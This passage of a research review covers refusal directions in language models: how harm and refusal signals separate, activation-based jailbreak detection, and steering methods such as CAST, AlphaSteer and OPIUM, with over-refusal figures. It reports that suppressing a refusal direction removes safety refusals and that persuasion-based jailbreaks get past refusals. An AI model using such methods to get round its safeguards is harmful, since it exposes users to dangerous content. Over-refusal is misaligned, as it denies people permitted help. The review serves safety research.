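Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does. In most of their experiments, they had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they suspected that training teaches a model to use those phrases in response to certain prompts. The direction may work at this shallow level by making refusal words more likely. They left open whether models also have a more general representation of declining to answer.

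The commenter then asked what would happen if the prompt did not require "Certainly" or "No". The researchers expected that the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No", but they reported no experiment. One would be useful, since the forced choice gives the model no way to decline. With ordinary requests, the direction does produce complete refusals, such as an apology in response to a question about baking a cake. The reply-inversion test is good evidence that the refusal direction is not simply a harm direction, but weaker evidence that it represents declining.

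### How separate harm and refusal are

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, and other studies have found similar values. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured 0.16 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared the harm direction in a multilingual model with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, and found a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer.

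The harm and refusal directions may be separate in only part of the model, though. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) could separate them in five model families, but mainly in late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and diverged most from layer 20 onwards. Activations in the middle layers might therefore carry a single signal for both harm and refusal.

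Low cosines between these directions are also easy to get. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations effectively use between 8 and 15 dimensions at the template token just before the reply in four models. At ordinary words, the estimate was more than 30 in the three models measured. A direction taken from so few dimensions will tend to be nearly perpendicular to one taken from the user's words, whatever the two represent. Zhao's team made a similar comparison.

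Wording might also explain Zhao's clusters. If refused harmless requests tend to contain alarming words and answered harmful ones do not, activations that grouped by wording would appear to group by refusal. Wording caused a similar problem in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which withdrew its claim that harm and refusal were separate features after finding that over-refusals triggered by alarming words had artificially lowered the cosine.

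Repeating the reply-inversion test gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter Llama run that compared it with random directions of the same size, the direction reversed no answers and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The follow-up evidence that the direction controls a judgement of harm therefore comes from a single model, in which most answers stayed the same.

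### Latent Guard

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, its activations might reveal harmful requests that it fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build Latent Guard, a detector that doesn't need a separate guard model. It classifies a request by whether the activation at the request's last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster.

They compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The largest reported gap was on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals. Latent Guard classified 75% of these correctly, and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8%. Latent Guard was not simply flagging more of everything, because it also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. Across the different kinds of attack, it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3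 or better.

The result also supports the distinction between harm and refusal. Qwen2 had answered these persuasive requests, yet its activations for three quarters of them still grouped with those for harmful requests. The harm signal also remained after further training taught models to accept harmful requests. Because that training was not aimed at the detector, it is little evidence of how Latent Guard would withstand an adaptive attack.

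### Prompt pairs and response pairs compared

Response pairs built on harmless requests also keep harm out of the comparison. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues) compares these pairs with prompt pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They wanted to know how many directions are needed to control refusal. A set of *k* perpendicular directions spans a *k*-dimensional subspace, which includes every combination of those directions. They say refusal has steering dimensionality *t* if control improves as the subspace grows to *t* dimensions and then levels off. This has to hold both when they add the directions to cause refusal and when they suppress them to prevent it. A reply counts as a success only if it shows the intended change in behaviour and remains coherent.

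| | Prompt pairs | Response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | 200 harmful and harmless requests | 200 pairs of refusing and affirmative answers to harmless requests |
| Activation used | End of the request | End of the finished answer |
| Kind of refusal studied | Refusal from safety training | Refusal in general |
| Result | One direction was enough | Five dimensions were not enough |

To test suppression, the researchers used harmful requests with no added instruction, with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with an instruction to refuse everything. They also used harmless requests with the instruction to refuse everything. The direction from prompt pairs suppressed safety refusals in both models but had little effect on refusals that followed the instruction to refuse everything.

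The response pairs failed in different ways in the two models. In Llama, suppressing the subspace had little effect in any of the four tests. In Qwen, suppressing it changed refusals but also damaged the text. Wang, Miehling and colleagues suggest that the subspace overlapped with activations that Qwen uses for other purposes.

#### Rival explanations

The experiment changed the kind of pair and the kind of refusal at the same time, so either could explain the result. A fuller design would also include response pairs for harmful requests and prompt pairs for refusals unrelated to safety. The results for Llama suggest that the kind of pair is at least partly responsible. The response-pair subspace failed even on plain harmful requests, where a single direction from prompt pairs worked, so the model had a suitable direction that the response pairs did not capture.

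One reason could be that the activations come from the end of a finished answer, where the model has already refused or complied, so they may reflect how the text ended more than the decision at the start. The answers also seem to have come from another model, Gemma 4 31B, and may not resemble what Llama and Qwen would write. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* avoids both problems by having the target model write its own contrasting answers and averaging the activations over the whole response.

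The average may also include differences in length and wording, a risk that *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of steering models towards acknowledging ambiguity, notes for free-form answers. Adding dimensions does not necessarily help. Wang and Miehling's team used methods that pick out the main patterns in the differences between answers. If five of these patterns concern length, topic and phrasing, a five-dimensional subspace could still miss refusal.

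The tests that tell a model to refuse everything have a separate problem, because the model must disobey an instruction to stop refusing. A mechanism for following instructions might keep producing refusals even if the model had a single direction for declining in other situations. But tests without such an instruction gave a similar result. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, many refusals for other reasons remained after a safety direction was suppressed.

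Chua and colleagues partly supply the missing comparison. They computed a direction from refusing and harmful replies to the same harmful requests, and in late layers it remained aligned with the refusal direction from prompts. But they obtained the harmful replies by suppressing the prompt-based direction, so their method itself produced some of the agreement. Wang and Miehling tested only two models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with 50 requests in each test. Their results show that the response pairs they used were a poor source of directions, but not that refusal in general needs more than five dimensions.

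### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model's reply that it doesn't know something may sound much like a refusal on safety grounds. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an early study of what produces such replies inside a model, found directions that track whether the model recognises a person, film or other named thing. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it didn't. The directions came from tools trained on the base model but also worked in the chat model, so chat training may have reused an existing signal for recognition.

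Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 matched sets of four prompts to compare the two kinds of refusal directly in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026). One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The knowledge version might name a fictional person, and the safety version might name a real private person. Each version has a control prompt that replaces the name with a target the model can properly help with.

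The team studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept a set only if all six models refused both prompts that called for refusal and answered both controls. For each kind of refusal, they computed the difference of means between the refused prompts and their controls. They also trained classifiers to separate refused prompts from controls for one kind of refusal and tested them on the other.

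| Original model | Highest cosine between the two refusal directions | Trained on safety, tested on knowledge | Trained on knowledge, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.794 | 84.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.789 | 80.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.711 | 85.9% | 58.6% |

Across all six models, the highest cosine ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. Both comparisons involve declining, but only the safety comparison involves harm and only the knowledge comparison involves missing information. Neither harm nor missing information can therefore explain the overlap by itself, which makes the result more informative about declining than a prompt pair alone. The common part might still represent something broader, such as a problem with the request.

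Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92–0.95 on a common direction midway between the two. This sounds like separate evidence for a shared mechanism, but it follows from the cosine. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of *c*, each one's projection on the direction midway between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

For cosines of 0.70 and 0.79 this gives 0.92 and 0.95. Even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

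The classifiers transferred much better from safety prompts to knowledge prompts than in the other direction, where they scored only slightly above chance (50%). Son's team infers that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals also depend on whether the request can be answered. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge classifier partly learned to recognise invented names. That would help it on knowledge prompts, where it scored about 95%, but not on safety prompts.

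#### Committing first and giving a reason later

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify": a shared mechanism commits the model to refusing, and later layers supply the grounds. To test this, they took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction not shared with the safety direction and projected both kinds of refusal onto it at every layer. The projections stayed near zero through most of the model and separated only near the end. In the final layer, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions contrasted "presently" with words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

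The timing is less certain than the difference in wording. Activations generally grow in later layers, so a projection can increase partly because the whole vector is larger. An early layer might also represent the reason for refusing along a direction that the final-layer comparison misses. Son's team found a similar concentration in late layers with other reference layers, but transfer from knowledge to safety was already poor in early layers. The two kinds of refusal therefore differ in some respect well before the model gives a reason.

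Other studies also find partial overlap. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used counterfactual prompts to find separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in knowledge and safety, which share some structure. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a mean cosine of only 0.087 between recognising that a question is unanswerable and refusing on safety grounds. This is compatible with Son's much higher figures because the models in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment* almost never refused outright. They detected that a question was unanswerable but still tried to answer it, much as a model can detect harm and still comply.

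#### What a "don't know" direction changes

Steering can make a model's replies sound ignorant without changing the information stored in the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared refusals with confident wrong answers to factual questions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the direction that separated them mainly favoured "As", the first word of replies such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

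Kazei added this direction just before the model answered 30 questions that it normally got wrong. At a strong setting, almost all replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one, and the rest went on to give an answer. Starting the reply with the opening words of a refusal, without changing any activations, produced about the same rate of refusal. When Kazei steered the other way on questions that the model normally refused, most replies became wrong answers, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise answer correctly. This reverse steering had little effect on questions that the model already answered correctly.

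So in this model, the direction controls how a reply begins, and the later text depends on what the model can recall. The test sets were small, and in Gemma 2 2B a very strong intervention turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals. Kazei did not test whether the direction overlaps with the one for safety refusals. Still, the result somewhat supports the LessWrong commenter's distinction between saying the words of a refusal and declining to answer.

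### Moral judgement and value priorities

A model might refuse because it has weighed whether a request is wrong, or because it has reacted to a narrower signal of harm. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied only the part of the activation that lay along a set of directions associated with moral content from one request into the other, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced. As the set grew from 1 direction to 16, the share of the effect reproduced for moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66. The share for refusal reached 0.27 with three directions and then levelled off at about 0.24, close to the effect of harm alone.

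Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend more on a signal of harm than on moral content in general. The gap is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and a related estimate of 0.21 had a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe test requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal used about as much of the moral content as judgement did (0.85 and 0.79), so the basis for refusal may well differ between models.

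Models also have to choose between values when they don't refuse. If a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest above the front door, a reply can give full instructions, add precautions or recommend a professional. In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (June 2026), Che and Wu looked for a common axis behind such choices. They wrote requests that set ten values against one another, including honesty, privacy, autonomy and helpfulness. A judge model scored how well each response preserved each of the two conflicting values, and the researchers tried to predict the difference between the two scores from the model's activations.

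In the simplest version of their method, each value has a number λ, called its loading, on one shared axis *a*. The predicted margin between values *i* and *j* is

$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)(a \cdot h),$$

where *h* is the activation after standardisation. If honesty had a loading of 2, privacy 1 and helpfulness 0, the difference would be 1 for honesty against privacy and 2 for honesty against helpfulness. Loadings from some conflicts can therefore predict the outcome of others. For pairs of values left out of the fitting, the method ranked responses correctly 69–81% of the time on average in five models, where chance is 50%.

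To test whether the value axis represented only refusal, Che and Wu computed a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B by comparing 434 refusals with other responses. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.3 and 0.5 at the layers the researchers used, and the value axis kept most of its ability to predict choices after they removed the refusal direction. The value axis also predicted choices better than the refusal direction did in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the difference was too small to be clear.

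Some overlap between the value axis and the refusal direction is expected, because the axis mostly separates helpfulness and autonomy from more protective values, and refusing usually favours protection over help. The axis is less reliable for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. The refusal direction in this comparison also came from responses to different requests, so it may include differences in topic. Mistral-7B is a clearer example of a model choosing between values without refusing. Only 5 of its 15,160 responses were refusals, too few to compute a refusal direction, but the value axis still predicted which value its answers would favour.

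## Steering refusal while a model runs

The operator of an open-weight model can use a refusal direction to control refusal without knowing what the direction represents. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the operator can adjust its strength between requests or turn it off. But a vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones too, and at high strengths it also worsens answers that have nothing to do with safety.

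### The cost of a stronger setting

The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, but they needed different steering strengths. Directions from safety prompts took effect at fairly low strengths, while those for incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities needed higher ones. The right strength also depends on the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the same kind of steering raised refusals most in Llama, less in Qwen and least in Gemma.

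O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the side effects of steering at two settings in Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They picked a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active when the model refused a dangerous request and held it at a high value on every prompt. The table also shows the results of adding a safety instruction to the system prompt instead. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

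| | No steering | Lower setting | Higher setting | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Moving from the lower to the higher setting stopped only about 5 more harmful requests per 100. It also added 28 refusals per 100 harmless requests and lowered the MMLU score by 23 points.

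O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the test answers, so over-refusal did not cause the lower scores. The steered model did, however, choose option C disproportionately often. They then tried a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, and accuracy fell again, sometimes by more. With that feature held high, the model wrote that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests similarly rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

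Adding a difference-of-means vector at a modest strength can have much smaller side effects. In *Always Refuse*, a two-page student abstract at the AAAI conference, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) added one to Llama 3.1 8B during the first few tokens of each reply. They tested it on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

| | No steering | Safety instruction | Steering |
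|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 45.1% | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

Over all the prompts, the refusal rate rose from 41.3% to 62.8%. The improvement of about 52% given in the abstract is relative. The harmless set had only 210 prompts, so the rise in its refusal rate from 5.2% to 7.1% is about four extra refusals. Borah and colleagues did not test knowledge or reasoning. Their printed formula subtracts the average for unsafe prompts from the average for safe ones, which would normally point away from refusal. Either the order is a misprint or they used a negative strength.

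### Refusing only when a condition holds

Harmless requests don't need steering, so *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) adds a test for whether to steer. Its method, CAST, uses one vector to recognise a category of request and another to cause refusal.

1. **Make the refusal vector.** The researchers join 100 ordinary instructions to typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, in every combination. They record activations over the openings and extract the main direction in which the two groups differ.
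2. **Make the condition vector.** They do the same with two groups of requests, averaging the activations over the whole prompt. For harm in general, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful requests from 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca.
3. **Set the test.** A search finds the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups of requests.
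4. **Check each new request.** At the chosen layer, software measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector.
5. **Steer or do nothing.** If the request passes the test, the software adds the refusal vector from then on. Otherwise it leaves the activations alone.

Writing *h* for the activation, *c* for the condition vector, *v* for the refusal vector and α for the strength, the rule is

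$$h' = h + f\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The similarity is the cosine between the activation and its projection onto *c*. In this basic form, it equals the absolute value of the cosine between the activation and *c*. With the condition vector (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold θ of 0.5, the activation (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.89 and triggers steering, while (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and does not.

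The search may also produce a rule that steers when the similarity is below the threshold instead of above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the best rule was to steer when the similarity fell below 0.048. A higher similarity need not mean a more harmful request, because the vector only has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. These are the refusal rates for three of them:

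| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained to refuse, turned down 76.2% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

The harmless half of this test was easy. It consisted of plain instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, drawn from Alpaca, the same collection that supplied the harmless requests for the condition vector. A vector that only distinguished Alpaca instructions from other text would also have scored well.

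An operator can define narrower conditions too. Lee and colleagues made separate vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health questions and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as refusing a request if it concerns hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a test makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which might suit a health assistant. The model also refused requests in categories they had not used to build the vectors, such as gambling. The restriction worked better when the permitted subject was clearly distinct from the others, so a model restricted to legal questions answered more off-topic requests than one restricted to hate speech. Rules that added refusals in one category while removing them in another tended to interfere with each other.

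### Later methods and an outside test

Later methods replace the on-off test with finer control. *ALTSTEER* describes two of them. AdaSteer varies the strength with the activation's position along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to intervene. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, dispense with a threshold and learn a matrix Δ that computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

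$$h' = h + \lambda\Delta h, \qquad \Delta h \approx 0 \text{ for harmless requests}, \qquad \Delta h \approx r \text{ for harmful ones,}$$

where *r* is the refusal vector and λ the strength. Suppose harmless requests gave activations such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful one gave (2, 1). A matrix that multiplied *r* by the second entry would add nothing to the first two and exactly *r* to the third. Sheng and colleagues find the directions that harmless activations hardly use and let the matrix respond only to those.

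The researchers tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak. The table compares it with CAST and with a plain refusal vector applied to every prompt.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks stopped | XSTest harmless requests answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Plain vector | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
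| Qwen2.5-7B, no steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Plain vector | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

With the plain vector, Llama refused almost every harmless question but could still do some maths, while Qwen answered most of the questions but lost nearly all its ability to do maths. CAST scored zero on maths in both models and in Gemma 2 9B. Sheng and colleagues blame the condition test, which they think wrongly classified maths problems as malicious requests. That would be consistent with a condition vector that captured the form of ordinary instructions rather than the content of harmful ones.

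*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison, was less favourable to AlphaSteer. It collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests refused and the second is the share of harmless neighbours answered.

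| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% / 98.6% | 32.2% / 99.2% | 31.2% / 97.1% | 18.2% / 98.8% |
| Plain vector | 95.6% / 66.8% | 89.9% / 63.2% | 88.4% / 47.8% | 87.1% / 28.4% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 82.4% | 67.5% / 91.4% | 81.5% / 70.8% | 58.5% / 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 84.4% | 77.2% / 96.0% | 88.5% / 65.3% | 87.6% / 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 94.2% | 73.2% / 95.8% | 87.7% / 73.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% |

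All three selective methods caused fewer refusals of harmless requests than the plain vector did, but they usually stopped somewhat fewer harmful ones too. No method was best in every case. AlphaSteer came close to an ideal result on Qwen, but on Llama it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. Most of the refused neighbours shared the harmful request's structure rather than its vocabulary. AlphaSteer protects only the kinds of harmless activation that went into its matrix, so an unfamiliar structure may be enough to trigger a refusal.

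General tests can miss this damage. On Llama, CAST reduced MMLU accuracy by 0.07 points, but the share of harmless neighbours answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU accuracy by about 10 points on both Mistral and Gemma, although it had left maths scores almost unchanged in Sheng's tests. CAST had wiped out maths scores in Sheng's tests, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3.4 points in the tests by Canesse and colleagues. The models and tests differed, and Canesse and colleagues tuned every method in the same way, so side effects probably depend a good deal on the set-up.

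*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) sets the steering strength separately for each token and reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models. ALTSTEER combines steering towards refusal with steering towards a constructive alternative. *Steering to Say No* (2026) lets an operator choose which subjects a vision-language model should decline. It reports that telling such a model to refuse often produced no refusal, so a vector based on that instruction mostly captured the meaning of the added text. The method instead supplies a fixed refusal as the reply and records the resulting activations.

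### Fewer mistaken refusals

An operator may instead want the model to refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) computes a "false refusal" vector from requests that only sound harmful and suppresses it. This vector overlaps with the one for warranted refusals, so the method first removes the shared part. If the warranted refusal vector were (1, 0) and the false refusal vector were (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the overlap (0.6, 0) would leave (0, 0.8). Suppressing the remainder doesn't directly change the activation along the warranted refusal direction, (1, 0).

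Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this idea by adding an adjusted refusal vector to every prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmless XSTest requests answered rose from 82.0% to 87.6%, and the share of jailbreaks stopped rose from 24.7% to 42.1%. In Llama, the share of jailbreaks stopped rose from 48.0% to 82.8%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0%. Qwen showed a similar drop in harmless requests answered.

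Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with an ordinary refusal vector and train a replacement of the same length. On harmful requests, the replacement should have the same effect as the original. On harmless ones it should have no effect. With *z* for the activation at a later layer, training reduces

$$\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{original}}\rVert^2_{\text{harmful}} + \lambda\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{unsteered}}\rVert^2_{\text{harmless}},$$

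where λ now sets the weight of the second aim. The researchers measured both kinds of error, using 318 difficult harmless requests and 320 harmful ones.

| Model | Steering | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.7% | 25.3% |
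| Llama-3.1-8B | Original vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OPIUM | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Qwen, OPIUM beat the unsteered model on both measures but lost nearly three quarters of the original vector's safety gain. The benefit for users came from fuller answers, since Qwen flatly refused slightly more harmless requests with OPIUM (5.7%) than without steering (4.7%). On Llama, OPIUM's scores on both measures lie roughly halfway between those of the unsteered model and the original vector. The original vector might do as well at a lower strength, so OPIUM would need to be compared with that.

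Steering a model for another purpose can also accidentally weaken its refusals. When Aravindan and colleagues steered Qwen towards corrigibility, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. Their training method returned the rate to roughly its original level and kept the intended change in behaviour.

### Which parts of the model carry the effect

Software adds the vector at one layer, but the reply depends on how later layers process it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between attention steps and MLPs. Keeping the steered values in 8–11% of the connections and restoring the rest to their unsteered values preserved 85% of the effect on the model's choice of words.

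The researchers then looked at attention, which has two parts. Attention scores set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and attention values are the information it takes from those positions. To isolate the scores, the researchers ran the model without steering before each new token and saved its scores. They then ran it again with steering, but with the saved scores in place. This made steering only 8.8% less effective on average, while doing the same with the attention values made it 64.0% less effective. Keeping the vector from directly entering the MLPs made it 45.2% less effective. The vector therefore works mainly by changing the information that moves between positions, while the model still attends to much the same positions.

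Cheng and colleagues trained two other kinds of refusal vector for Gemma and Llama. These had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another and with the difference-of-means vector, but at least about 90% of their important connections overlapped, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. Quite different directions may therefore all cause refusal because they act through the same later connections. However, Cheng and colleagues applied all three vectors at the same layer, so the result doesn't show that vectors at other layers would use those connections too.

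Cheng and colleagues also found that these vectors kept most of their effect after 85–96% of their entries were set to zero. They hope that more selective vectors will do less harm to the text.

### Larger models

If steering weakens as models grow, results from small models will say little about large ones. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied contrastive activation addition to models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They measured how far steering at the best layer changed the models' choice between refusing and complying in multiple-choice questions. The effect shrank with size, and they summarised it with the curve

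$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, with almost none after that. The formula has three adjustable numbers and the study has three model sizes, so the good fit is no evidence that larger models would follow the same curve.

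Steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at every model size. Ali and colleagues tentatively attribute this to safety training. These results come from multiple-choice questions, whereas the refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues found worked in written replies from models of up to 72 billion parameters. The Llama 2 results therefore give some reason to expect steering to weaken in larger models, but not to stop working. Sheng and colleagues list larger models and reasoning models as open questions for AlphaSteer.

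### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An operator could also write an instruction or train the model further. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these options on hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to work a concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

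$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing in the concept if that makes the text unreadable.

Prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Of the methods that work on activations, only one, which Wu and colleagues had trained for both detection and steering, was competitive. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference of means. The difference of means was, however, among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text.

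Steering with sparse autoencoders has since improved somewhat. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept only the features that matched a tag well and showed signs of influencing the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still trailed prompting. Because the features were selected this way, the result doesn't show that an operator could steer equally well towards any chosen concept.

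AxBench did not cover refusal, where the comparison with prompting is more even. Borah and colleagues found that steering stopped far more jailbreaks than a safety instruction, with about the same number of mistaken refusals. Jailbreaks work by getting the model to ignore its instructions, so they may have less effect on a vector that the operator adds from outside. Lee and colleagues found that CAST was generally better than an instruction at keeping a model to one subject. In O'Brien's experiment, though, the instruction preserved general ability far better. It also defended better against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reducing their average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% for the stronger steering.

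These steering results come from experiments on open-weight models, not deployed products. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the losses in ability caused by steering had to be understood and dealt with before the technique could be used in practice. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 detect abuse but do not steer the replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggested combining a classifier with steering, and steering the model only on prompts that the classifier can't confidently label.

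## The same pairs as a training signal: preference optimisation

A steering vector works only while software keeps adding it. Preference optimisation can use the same response pairs to build a change into the model's weights. One response in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A developer would choose the refusal for a harmful request and the helpful answer for a harmless request that only sounds alarming, such as the question about killing a Python process. Pairs of the second kind train the model against over-refusal.

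Preference optimisation works by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so each refusal must be paired with the answer to its own prompt. A difference of means is the same however the refusals and answers are paired.

### From rewards to a loss on pairs

To train on preferences, developers used to fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then use it in reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to pursue the same goal with a single loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Their method is usually called DPO.

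The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. It assumes that every answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of someone preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and an advantage of 1 gives 0.73.

The goal of training is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before preference training. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The model that best meets this goal is

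$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical, but solving the equation for the reward gives

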